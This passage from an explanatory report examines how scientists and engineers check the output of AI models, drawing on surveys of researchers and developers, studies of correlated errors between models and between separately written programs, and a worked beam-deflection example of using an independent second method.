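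Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that the lab studied 249,834 conversations, and that 56% of those with an actionable task were consequential or high-stakes. The share of all conversations must be smaller, unless every conversation contained an actionable task.

The finding rules out the claim that people delegate only low-stakes work, but it is weaker evidence about experts because it covers Claude users in general. These users were most likely to bring consequential work when they wanted professional guidance, especially on legal or financial questions. Someone who asks Claude about a tenancy dispute often has no legal expertise, and the alternative may be an expensive lawyer or no advice at all. By contrast, an engineer at Anthropic who keeps a difficult design task rather than delegating it is able to do the work herself.

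Experts may also prefer to hand over minor tasks even when most of their conversations with a model are about consequential work. Suppose that 80 of an accountant's 100 tasks are consequential, and that she takes half of those and all 20 minor ones to a model. Two-thirds of her conversations will be about consequential work, although she is twice as likely to delegate a minor task. To detect her preference, the researchers would need to know about the 40 tasks she didn't hand over.

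"Delegate" can also mean either getting a model's help with a task or handing the task over completely. Anthropic's staff used Claude for most of their work but could fully hand over only a small part of it. The SALT Lab found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. Giving a model a task with a large L isn't careless if a good check follows, as it did for the design load.

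But people can adapt an answer without checking it. A tenant may rewrite Claude's letter in her own words and leave in a deadline that Claude got wrong. These judgements also came from Claude, which answered the researchers' questions about each conversation but couldn't see what people did with the text afterward.

Scientists hand over consequential work too. 许 reports that more than a quarter of those in OpenAI's study used ChatGPT to evaluate manuscripts. Bik found this worrying because many journals restrict or forbid AI in peer review. A careless review can get a sound paper rejected or a flawed one published. The paper's author bears most of the harm, so a reviewer who considers only the consequences for themselves will check too little.

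Most plausibly, experts use language models for important work but try to leave the output unchecked only on minor tasks. The staff interviews support this interpretation, and the SALT Lab's results are consistent with it. Usage data can't confirm it because they don't show who checked what.

### What usage logs can and cannot show

A log records what someone asked and what the model answered, but normally not whether the answer was right or whether anyone used it. Suppose a biologist asks how many mice an experiment needs, gets the answer 24 and closes the window. She may have confirmed the number with a statistics program, copied it straight into a grant application or decided that it was absurd. The log is the same in all three cases. Only copying the number could be overreliance, and even then the number may have been correct.

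Tasks that people keep for themselves leave no record. Anthropic sensibly tries to fill this gap by comparing Claude use with research time, but the comparison can only show that scientists use Claude relatively little for gathering data. It can't show whether they tried Claude and found it unreliable, never thought of using it, or had to do the work at the bench.

Privacy also limits all of these studies of scientists and of Claude users, because programs sorted the conversations so that the researchers didn't have to read them. Anthropic admits that its tool is sensitive to how a question is worded, and that mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the text. The outside groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that they could read, but some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories on Claude's data.

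Most of the authors also have a stake in the results. The three people who wrote the ChatGPT study all work for OpenAI, one as a paid contractor, and Anthropic did its own studies of its staff and of scientists. The SALT Lab was free to publish findings that Anthropic disliked, although the company could review the work for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and material that might help people misuse Claude. A company that sells a model gains from evidence that scientists use it widely and save time. It gains less from reporting that nearly half of them find checking a burden, or that its own engineers could hand over so little without supervision, so those results deserve more weight.

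These companies can't easily collect evidence of checking, because much of it happens outside the chat window, in a test run, a reference book or a rough calculation on paper.

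## How do scientists and engineers check what a model gives them?

Usage logs leave out most checking, so studying it requires asking people or watching them. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) reports a survey, conducted in July and August 2025, of researchers who write code, almost all of them at universities in the United States. Those who used AI for programming described one recent task they had used it for and explained how they had decided whether the output was acceptable. Of the 527 written accounts, 506 were specific enough to analyze.

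Students were the largest group, at 41%, and the median respondent had been programming for six years. About 62% mainly used ChatGPT, and few used agents.

| Check mentioned | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | 267 | 52.8% |
| Inspecting the output | 114 | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 98 | 19.4% |
| Inspecting a plot | 82 | 16.2% |
| Using domain knowledge or intuition | 56 | 11.1% |
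| Consulting documentation or other references | 45 | 8.9% |
| Comparing with a known result | 38 | 7.5% |
| Automated tests | 14 | 2.8% |
| Asking the AI to explain | 14 | 2.8% |
| Review by another person | 10 | 2.0% |
| Calculating by hand | 6 | 1.2% |
| Asking a second AI | 2 | 0.4% |

Of the accounts, 49% mention one check and 44% mention two or more. The rest mention none that O'Brien and colleagues could classify.

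The researchers counted a check only if the survey respondent mentioned it. If someone wrote that the plot looked right, they counted that as inspecting a plot but not as running the code, even though the code had to run to produce the plot. They also took "I tested it" to mean running the code by hand, unless the respondent mentioned something like unit tests, which are small programs that check other code automatically. Respondents therefore probably did more checking than the table shows, though some may have exaggerated because they were describing their own diligence.

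A single account is also weak evidence of a person's habits. In another part of the survey, 29% of the same respondents said they regularly use unit tests, about ten times the share who mentioned automated tests in their accounts. Some of them may have skipped testing the model's code, and others may have been describing a task that didn't need a unit test, such as changing the colors of a plot.

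Most of the common checks involve only the code, its output and the respondent's sense of what looks right. References, known results, automated tests, colleagues, hand calculations and other AI tools can add outside evidence, but at most 23% of accounts mention any of these. O'Brien and colleagues think this distinction is more useful than the usual one between formal and informal checks, because a quick comparison with a textbook value is informal but still adds independent evidence.

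### Plots, error messages and equations

People checked some kinds of work much more thoroughly than others. In 56 of the 100 accounts about plots, they mentioned looking at the plot. One respondent called the result "literally visually validated", and another wrote, "I probably accept it immediately". Relying on a look at the plot is sensible if the request was to thicken a line or change a color, because the plot shows whether the change worked. It is much riskier if the code also groups or filters the data before drawing them. One respondent did compare the points on the graph with the data.

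In debugging, people often judged a fix by whether the error message had gone. They reported running the code in 57 of the 88 debugging accounts, and in 31 it was the only check. But an error message can disappear while the problem remains. Suppose a script stops because some entries in a column of concentrations read "n/a". A model can get it running again by replacing those entries with zeros, which makes the average too low. It can also delete the rows, but the average will still be too low if the instrument printed "n/a" whenever a concentration was too high to measure.

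O'Brien and colleagues could not tell from the accounts how many fixes only corrected syntax and how many changed the science. Respondents seem to have had some sense of the difficulty. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average confidence in their evaluation was lower for debugging (3.86) than for other tasks (4.19). For plots it was 4.32.

Mathematical and scientific computing, such as solving equations or writing simulations, got the most varied checks:

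| Task | Accounts | Only ran the code | More than one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 88 | 35% | 38% |
| Data handling | 121 | 21% | About half |
| Statistical analysis | 55 | 13% | 51% |
| Mathematical and scientific computing | 59 | 12% | 58% |

Respondents compared such output with published results, textbook examples or an earlier version of the same software. One calculated a few electric currents by hand to see whether the tool's answer was physically possible. Another needed a function with "heavy math" that they didn't fully understand, so they wrote test cases and confirmed that the function gave the results they expected. These tasks are easier to check this way because an equation often has a special case with a known solution, which is harder to find for a messy table of survey data.

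People who worked with data sometimes ran their own tests with known answers. One wrote two small files of invented entries, where the right answer was obvious, and ran the model's code on them. Another tried a statistical method on a small data set with a known result. Others looked for specific signs of error, such as asymmetry in a matrix that should have been symmetric.

A few respondents admitted that they checked less when they were busy or the code got long. One wrote, "The more complicated it gets, the less I read it", and said they then resorted to running the code to see what happened. Long, complicated code takes more effort to read, but it also has more places where an error could go unnoticed.

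None of this shows that scientists check too little, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. The right amount of checking varies with the task, and they had no record of which outputs were wrong.

### Why a program that runs can still be wrong

Running the code was by far the most common check, but it catches only some errors. A program stops if the computer can't carry out an instruction, for example because a file is missing, but it can also run to the end and give a result that doesn't answer the researcher's question.

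Suppose a biologist has one blood measurement from each of 100 patients and asks a language model for code to merge them with a list of the patients' ages. Ten patients are on the list twice. A standard merge pairs each of their measurements with both entries and produces 110 rows, so those ten patients count double in any average. The program reports no error and the average looks plausible. Running the program again would give the same result, but the biologist can find the mistake by counting the rows.

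For *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), Gu, Shang and colleagues gave questions written by data scientists to Code Interpreter, an early OpenAI tool that wrote and ran its own code, and picked ten of its analyses. The code ran in all ten, but eight gave a wrong answer. For example, when the question was how many items bought in November had been returned, the tool counted every returned unit, while the analyst wanted the number of different products. When asked for the top-rated Nivea products, it missed those listed under the brand name "Nivea Men". In another case, it confused the percentage of a genre's films and series that are in a given language with the percentage of that language's films and series that belong to the genre.

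The tool is now several generations old, and current models would probably avoid some of these errors. But Gu and colleagues expect misunderstandings to persist whatever the model, because people's requests are ambiguous. For example, "how many items" can reasonably mean units or products. If the code answers a different question from the one the person meant, someone who looks only at the code may find nothing wrong.

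### How data analysts found the errors

Gu and colleagues then watched 22 people check these analyses. The participants all analyzed data at a large software company, and they included software engineers, program managers and a finance manager. They could see the tool's explanation, its code and the data at each step, but couldn't ask it follow-up questions. Together they carried out 52 checks.

In 41 of the 52, they started with the procedure. They read the explanation or the code to find out what the tool had done, and sometimes looked at the data to help them follow it. They often became suspicious when something clashed with what they already knew. One thought 2,800 flights a day "felt like a lot". Another saw *Jurassic World* in a list that was supposed to contain only Bollywood films.

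On 31 occasions, an analyst noticed a possible error but still had to confirm it. In 17 of these cases, the analyst then focused on the data, switching from the procedure in 13 of them. For example, one analyst realized that the tool had not considered Nivea Men and filtered the original table to look for the missing products. Others checked whether percentages added up to 100, or repeated one of the tool's steps themselves to see whether they got the same rows.

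Starting with the tool's account of its work can mislead people, because the account may contain the same misunderstanding as the answer. This happened to two of the analysts. One used the tool's explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like, then accepted the wrong answer because it matched. The other doubted a table of results but stopped doubting it after comparing the explanation and code with the data. Both checked carefully, but they might have done better to decide what the answer should look like before reading how the tool had reached it.

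In 18 of the 52 checks, Gu and colleagues recorded no moment when the analyst noticed a possible problem. Only 13 of the 52 checks involved a correct analysis, so in at least five the analysis was wrong and the analyst was not recorded noticing a problem. The analysts had just seen an example of a wrong answer, knew that more might follow and could take their time, so checks in an ordinary working week may catch less. But the analysts had never seen these data before, and people who work with their own data are better placed to notice an odd number.

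Their backgrounds affected where they looked. Some software engineers went straight to the code, while several people who had spent years with large spreadsheets preferred the tables. Some were less confident because they didn't know Python, the language the tool used, but it was still possible to check the tool's work without it. One analyst with no Python experience worked out how to answer the question in SQL, a language for querying databases, and compared those steps with the tool's.

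### How professional developers check code

Professional software developers seem to read more of the code. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 of them work with AI agents for 45 minutes each between August and October 2025. All had at least three years of professional experience and chose their own tasks. "Vibing" in the title refers to vibe coding, which means trusting the AI's code instead of reviewing it carefully.

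Nine of the 13 carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Seven of these nine also tried the program out by running commands or clicking through its interface. Huang and colleagues say all nine were working within their expertise, but elsewhere in the paper they list one of them as working outside it.

Three other developers, who had unfamiliar tasks, watched what the agent decided to do and how the program behaved, but did not necessarily read the code. Two refused to let the agent install extra software, and the third used a debugger, a tool for stepping through a program as it runs, to find out why the agent's code misbehaved. The last of the 13 wrote his own code and used the agent only to explain the existing program.

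This difference fits the rule for checking. Reading unfamiliar code takes longer, so c is higher, and the reader is less likely to recognize an error, so d is lower. Watching the program run takes less knowledge, but it reveals only errors that affect what the developer happens to try. For example, a login page can work for every password the developer tries and still store the passwords where anyone can read them.

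Reading every change is also easier when the changes are small. The developers typically asked agents for about two steps at a time, even when their plan had 70. Five of them said they tested more systematically with agents than without, and one had the agent write tests for every change.

Huang and colleagues also surveyed 99 experienced developers. Of those who brought up whether agents could produce code that needed no changes or checks, 23 said agents were unsuitable for this and five said they were suitable. One respondent reviewed the agent's code independently because "I am responsible for all code and deliverables".

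The paper's title is broader than its evidence supports. The thirteen people the researchers observed knew they were being recorded, so they probably reviewed code more carefully than they do when working alone. The researchers also sent a survey to 4,141 people who had been active in AI-related projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and 6% responded. The study doesn't show how many errors the reviews caught. One developer said that agents had helped him finish a conversion in three days that would have taken about two weeks, and that he didn't think anyone had found a bug since. He may be right, but nobody had planted errors to test whether the reviews would catch them.

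These nine out of 13 developers are hard to compare with the 19% of researchers who mentioned reading the code, because the developers were under observation, whereas the researchers were recalling a task and may have left things out. The two groups also write code for different purposes. A company may depend on a program for years, and other people have to maintain it, but a scientist may need a script for a single figure. L is smaller in that case, so less reading may be enough.

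### Experience, confidence and checks

O'Brien and colleagues found no reliable difference in years of programming experience between researchers who mentioned each of the five most common checks and those who did not. The number of checks was also unrelated to experience (r = −.03). Beginners may still check less well than experts, because two people can both write that they looked at the output when only one of them knows which values are physically impossible.

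Respondents rated how confident they were that they could do the task without AI, that the tool could do it, and that they could evaluate the output. Confidence in doing it alone rose with experience (r = .28), but confidence in the tool did not (r = −.01). On average, respondents with less than about 3.7 years of programming experience were more confident in the tool than in themselves, and the opposite was true for those with more.

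The change is not sudden in the fourth year. Experience explains only about 4% of the variation in the gap between the two ratings, so there must have been many exceptions to the trend. Ratings of the tool may also have stayed flat because of the survey's design. Respondents described a task for which they had chosen to use AI, and people seldom choose it for tasks they expect it to get wrong.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that less experienced programmers may use AI for work they couldn't do alone, while experienced ones use it to save time. If so, beginners are using much the same checks as everyone else, but on code they couldn't have written themselves.

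People's confidence in their evaluation had little to do with the checks they reported. It was correlated with their confidence in the tool (r = .33) and in doing the task alone (r = .30), but hardly at all with the number of checks (r = .05). Knowing which of the five most common checks someone had mentioned didn't help predict it either. Confidence in the tool and confidence in oneself were unrelated (r = .02), so the first two correlations can't be explained by some people simply giving high ratings to everything.

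People who are confident in their own coding ability have a reasonable basis for trusting their evaluation of a model's code, since someone who could have written the code has a better idea of what can go wrong with it. Confidence in the tool is a worse basis, because a more reliable tool is more likely to give a right answer but doesn't make its user better at recognizing a wrong one. O'Brien and colleagues think that for some people trust may partly replace checking.

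They also suggest that short written accounts may be too crude to reveal a real connection. A simple count of checks gives a glance at the output the same weight as a comparison with a known result, which is usually far better evidence. Few people mentioned known results or hand calculations, so the researchers didn't test whether people who used those checks were more confident. The data can't settle which explanation is right, but they do suggest that you can learn little about a check from how confident a colleague is in it.

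### What developers say about trust and review

Surveys of software developers are much larger, but many come from companies with something to sell. The most quoted figures are from Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), based on a survey of more than 1,100 developers. In it, 96% said they did not fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's recorded history). Sonar sells software that checks code, and it recruited some of the developers from its own user community. Okuneva, a product marketing manager at Sonar, uses the same figures in *The AI trust gap* to argue for automated checking tools.

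The two percentages are less alarming than they look side by side. The 96% includes people who trust nearly everything a model writes as well as people who trust none of it, and few engineers would fully trust a colleague's code either. The 52% who don't always check include anyone who follows the rule for checking by reading every important change but skipping throwaway scripts. ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* reported in its headline that nearly half of developers "don't check" AI-generated code, but the survey did not find that. Code can also go through tests and a colleague's review after a developer commits it. ITPro adds that 67% of respondents in an earlier survey by the software company Cloudsmith said they reviewed code before it went into use.

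Sonar's questions about the code itself are more informative. Sixty-one percent of the developers agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable, and 38% said AI code took more effort to review than code written by human colleagues. These answers are opinions, but they are about errors that a quick look is likely to miss.

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), from the company behind a question-and-answer site for programmers, had 30,903 responses. It asked how much people trust AI output at work, and 14,304 answered:

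| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Don't trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

Nearly half of respondents said their trust depends on how easy the output is to check, and another third said it depends on how much is at stake. These factors correspond to c and L in the rule for checking, so most respondents at least say they think about trust in those terms. The survey didn't cover whether they then check the output. Our World in Data (2026) also notes that the respondents chose to take part and are not a random sample of developers.

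Stack Overflow's figures don't show that trust has soared either. It counts everyone with some level of trust to get 87%, and calls this a huge increase from 31% the year before. But its *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gave the earlier figure as 29% and described it as trust in the accuracy of AI. Someone who trusts a model's code only when it is easy to verify counts toward the 87%, but could easily have said a year earlier that they didn't trust its accuracy.

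Developers also seem to use AI mostly where they can judge the result. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know, and only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Huang and colleagues similarly saw developers reading the code closely when the work was familiar.

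But reading takes time, and agents write code faster than people can review it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. Half said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools. A pull request is a proposed change that a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the program. Forty-five percent called review capacity their biggest bottleneck, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones.

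Many organizations have responded by having AI review the code too. In the same survey, 47% said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, while only 14% said they had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and gains if companies see review as a bottleneck. Kerner doesn't report how often a person also reads the code. If nobody does, an agent that misunderstood the request when writing the code may misunderstand it the same way when reviewing it.

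## Why does a second method catch errors that rereading misses?

A second check, whether by an agent or a person, helps only if it catches errors that the first one missed.

Suppose that two checks each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, the second check misses 20% of whatever got past the first, so together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Often, though, an error that fools one check is more likely to fool the other. Correlation measures this on a scale from 0, when the misses are independent, to 1, when both checks miss exactly the same errors. If each check misses a share m of errors and the correlation is ρ, the share that both miss is

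m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

With a correlation of 0.5, two checks that each miss 20% together miss 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%, three times as many as independent checks would. For 1,000 errors, the first check leaves 200, and the correlation decides how many of those the second one catches:

| Correlation | Errors left after both checks | Share of the 200 that the second check catches |
|---|---|---|
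| 0 | 40 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 80 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 120 | 40% |
| 1 | 200 | 0% |

A less accurate check can therefore be the better second check if it is more independent of the first. A rough estimate that misses half of all errors, independently of the first check, leaves only 100 of the 1,000 errors. Correlation with the first check also reduces the time a second check saves. Another three-hour check of the design load would have saved 1.6 hours if it caught 80% of the remaining errors, but only 0.8 hours at a correlation of 0.5.

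Engineers rarely know how correlated two checks are, but they can ask what the checks share, such as a reader, an assumption or a set of requirements.

### Rereading and asking the same model again

Rereading works fairly well for catching slips. A reader who overlooked a missing minus sign because she was tired may see it the next morning. It works badly for catching misunderstandings, because she still has them when she rereads. If she wrongly believes that an instrument reports temperatures in Celsius, a formula that treats them as Celsius will look right each time.

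Language models have a similar problem with their own output. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models corrected their own errors less often than errors that came from outside. This shortfall, which the paper calls a blind spot, averaged 64.5%. Pasting an answer into a new conversation as someone else's work may therefore help. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), small models also became much better at judging their own solutions after training on that task. But more rounds of self-checking are not always better. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that as models kept checking and correcting, they became less able to recognize the correct answers among those that remained.

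Another common check is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) tested this on medical exam questions, with eight answers to each. On three sets of questions, all eight answers agreed 55% to 59% of the time, and 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Repeating a question mainly reveals errors that vary between attempts, so it can miss something false that the model has learned and gives as its answer every time.

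Telling the model to play devil's advocate against its own answer changed none of the 746 unanimous votes. When the researchers supplied documents with evidence against the answer, 14% to 27% of the wrong votes changed, as did 3% to 6% of the right ones. The documents had nearly as much effect without the devil's-advocate instruction, so most of the effect came from the new evidence.

Even then, most wrong answers stayed the same, and a changed answer was weak evidence that the original was wrong. If 180 of 1,000 unanimous answers are wrong, and the documents change 20% of the wrong ones and 4% of the right ones, then 36 wrong answers and about 33 right ones change. A changed answer is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show which answer to use.

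### Asking a different model

A second language model may repeat the first one's mistake, even if it comes from another company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public set of results, covering 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On another set, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

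Pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers somewhat more often, but on the first set the difference was only about two percentage points after Kim and colleagues controlled for accuracy. More accurate models made more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but the trend suggests that better models won't automatically be better at checking each other.

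Part of the models' agreement on wrong answers may come from the test itself. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even people working independently would tend to choose the same ones. Answer keys also contain mistakes, and when two models correctly answer a question whose key is wrong, both are marked wrong for the same answer. This could make accurate models' errors look more correlated than they are.

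Still, shared errors make agreement much less reassuring. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors were independent and they chose among the wrong options at random, only about 2% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5 and they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both were wrong, about 9% of those answers would be wrong. That is better than one model's 20% error rate, but more than four times the rate expected if the errors were independent.

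Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because weaker models can outvote a strong one. But a majority vote of 15 independent voters, each right only 75% of the time, would be right about 98% of the time, so the models' errors must have overlapped a great deal. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a user couldn't have known which one.

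People also use models to judge which of two systems gives better answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. In up to 28% of comparisons, a test that counted every vote as independent showed a significant difference between the systems, but a test that allowed for shared errors did not. The best combination of judges tested mixed leading commercial models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download.

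*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that taking the most common answer from a panel of different models can pick right answers better than a model trained to score each step of the reasoning. According to its analysis, this depends above all on low correlation between the models' errors. Disagreement between two models is often more useful to an engineer than agreement, because if the question has a single answer, at least one of the models must be wrong.

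### Separately written programs that fail together

People make correlated errors too. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make software for aircraft and reactors more reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams wrote the same program separately. The system would run all the versions at once and use the majority output. The promised benefits depended on the versions failing independently.

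In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 students at two universities. Each wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested extensively.

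Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right in more than 99% of cases. At those failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases if their failures had been independent. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of those, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found appeared in two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not always at limited precision. Others tested whether three points lay on a straight line by the angle they formed. For points on a line, that angle can be 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. Shared faults occurred across both universities, and the program by the student with the most experience of such systems had several.

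Knight and Leveson suggest that the remaining errors may be so similar because compilers and tests remove the unusual slips and leave the misconceptions that many people share. If so, careful testing improves a program but makes its remaining errors harder for another programmer to find.

The experiment used students and short programs, and some supporters of N-version programming criticized it. Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed their work. They had concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it was useless.

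In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting attempts passed the 200 test cases. Of these 48 programs, 27 made no mistakes in a million further cases. But two or more of the others failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

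Most of these programs made the same geometry mistake. The task was to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and the agents used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far too big when the triangle is flat. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. Using another programming language often made no difference. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same cases.

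Majority voting still cut failures from an average of 387 cases for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed in 10,469 cases. The worst groups of three still failed in 419 cases, because voting can't remove an error that two of the three programs share. Although 68% of the groups never failed, most of these contained at least two programs that were flawless on their own.

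Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found similar limits in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which tested 12 models, several of them now old, on 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among five programs raised the share that passed every test from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from one model, voting gave only 24% of the expected gain. Varying the prompts made almost no difference. Failures overlapped even more on unusual inputs, such as the largest size a program has to handle, where an engineer would most want a second check.

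### Second methods and the errors they can find

A second method reaches the answer in a different way, such as by using another physical principle, a case whose answer is already known, or a measurement. The researchers in the coding survey seldom mentioned such checks, although many of these checks take only minutes.

| Second method | Errors it can find | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checking units | A missing length or time, or two quantities swapped | A wrong number, such as 5 in place of 1 |
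| Limiting cases, such as zero load or a very long beam | Wrong signs, or a result that grows when it should shrink | Errors that disappear in the limit |
| Conservation laws for mass, energy or charge | Terms lost or counted twice | Wrong flows that still add up |
| Data with a known answer | Faulty code, or a misread convention | Errors in situations the data don't cover |
| Rough hand calculation | Errors of a factor of two or more | Small errors |
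| Separate implementation from the same requirements | Coding slips | Misunderstandings that both programmers share |
| Simulation compared with a formula | The wrong formula, or mistakes in the simulation | Assumptions that both share |
| Proof checker | Steps that don't follow, or forgotten cases | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
| Experiment | False assumptions about the real world | Effects that are too small or rare to measure |

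Data analysts can borrow some of these ideas. Counting rows before and after a merge is like checking a conservation law, because 100 patients should not become 110.

Known answers are especially useful in cryptography, where output looks random whether it is right or wrong. In *Claude Code Can Debug Low-level Cryptography*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda describes writing a new digital signature program that kept rejecting valid signatures. A test with published example data revealed the fault immediately, but not its location. He looked for it for half an hour, gave up and tried Claude Code. He could judge any fix by running the test, whether or not the model's explanation was convincing.

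The best second method depends on which error is most likely. An engineer who worries that the model made an algebra mistake can have another program do the algebra. But if she worries that it misread the problem, she has to go back to the drawing or the original request, because a program that starts from the model's equations won't catch that error.

### A beam that sags five times too little

Suppose an engineer asks a model how far a floor beam will sag in the middle. The beam is 6 meters long and carries an even load of 5 kilonewtons per meter. It is simply supported, which means that it rests on a support at each end and is free to tilt there. Its bending stiffness, written EI, is 1.6 × 10⁷ N·m². The correct formula for the sag is

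5wL⁴ / 384EI,

where w is the load per meter and L is the length. This gives 5 × 5,000 × 6⁴ / (384 × 1.6 × 10⁷) = 0.0053 meters, or 5.3 mm. But the model uses wL⁴ / 384EI, the formula for a beam whose ends are fixed so that they cannot tilt, and answers 1.1 mm. If the beam has to carry a machine that tolerates a sag of only 3 mm, the engineer will approve a beam that bends too much.

She checks the units first. Newtons per meter times meters to the fourth power, divided by newton-square meters, gives meters, as it should. She then checks that doubling the length makes the sag 16 times as large, and it does. Finally, she calculates an upper bound. The beam would sag more if the whole 30-kilonewton load were concentrated in the middle, and the formula for that case, PL³ / 48EI, gives 8.4 mm. The model's answer is below this limit.

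The wrong answer passes all of these checks because none of them tests how the ends are held. The two formulas differ only by a factor of 5, so they have the same units and depend on length in the same way. An upper bound can only rule out an answer that is too large.

Numerical integration of the beam's bending does expose the error. A beam that is free to tilt at its ends has no bending moment there, and at a distance x from one end the moment is wx(L − x)/2. Dividing this by EI gives how sharply the beam curves at that point. By symmetry the beam is level in the middle, so the engineer only needs half of it:

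1. She divides the half-beam into strips 1 meter long, centered 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 meters from the support.
2. She calculates the moment at the center of each strip, which gives 6.9, 16.9 and 21.9 kN·m.
3. She multiplies each moment by the length of the strip and by its distance from the support, and divides by EI. The strips contribute 0.2, 1.6 and 3.4 mm to the sag.

The total is 5.2 mm, close to the exact value and nearly five times the model's answer. Smaller strips would bring it to 5.3 mm.

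A lower bound would have worked too. If half the load sat in the middle of the beam and the other half directly over the supports, the beam would sag by half of 8.4 mm, or 4.2 mm. The evenly spread load must cause more sag than this.

| Check | Model's answer (1.1 mm) | Correct answer (5.3 mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Passes | Passes |
| Doubling the length gives 16 times the sag | Passes | Passes |
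| Less than 8.4 mm | Passes | Passes |
| More than 4.2 mm | Fails | Passes |
| Numerical integration (5.2 mm) | Fails | Passes |

The integration works as a check because the engineer took the supports from the problem herself. If she had asked the same model to write the integration program, it might have treated the ends as fixed again, and the program would have given about 1.1 mm. The two wrong results would then have agreed. The integration also uses the same stiffness and load values as the formula, so it can't show whether the contractor installed a different beam. She can find that out only by inspecting or measuring the beam.

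### What a proof checker settles

The most thorough way to check the reasoning in a mathematical proof is to use a proof checker such as Lean or Isabelle. Someone first writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language. The checker then tests whether every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. It is unaffected by most things that mislead a human reader, such as fatigue or a confident tone. If it accepts the proof, the formal theorem follows from its assumptions.

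People still have to decide whether the formal theorem means what they intended. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A programmer who wants to prove that two counts a and b are equal might write a − b = 0, and Lean would accept a valid proof of this for 3 and 5, even though they are different. Readers also need to check the file for extra assumptions, since a valid proof can rest on a false one.

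OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, and the result needed both kinds of checking. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, describes how the result came with a Lean proof and how researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

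The hypothesis was about how running time grows as problems get larger without limit, so testing the new algorithm on a finite set of problems could not have settled the matter. The Lean proof settled whether the argument was valid, but experts still had to confirm that the file defined 3-SAT and running time in the usual way. The simpler proofs helped with this because a mathematician can follow a short argument in familiar terms without relying on the formal definitions. They were probably not fully independent, since the people who wrote them knew the original result, but an error in the translation into Lean would not have affected them.

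### A counterexample that is easy to check

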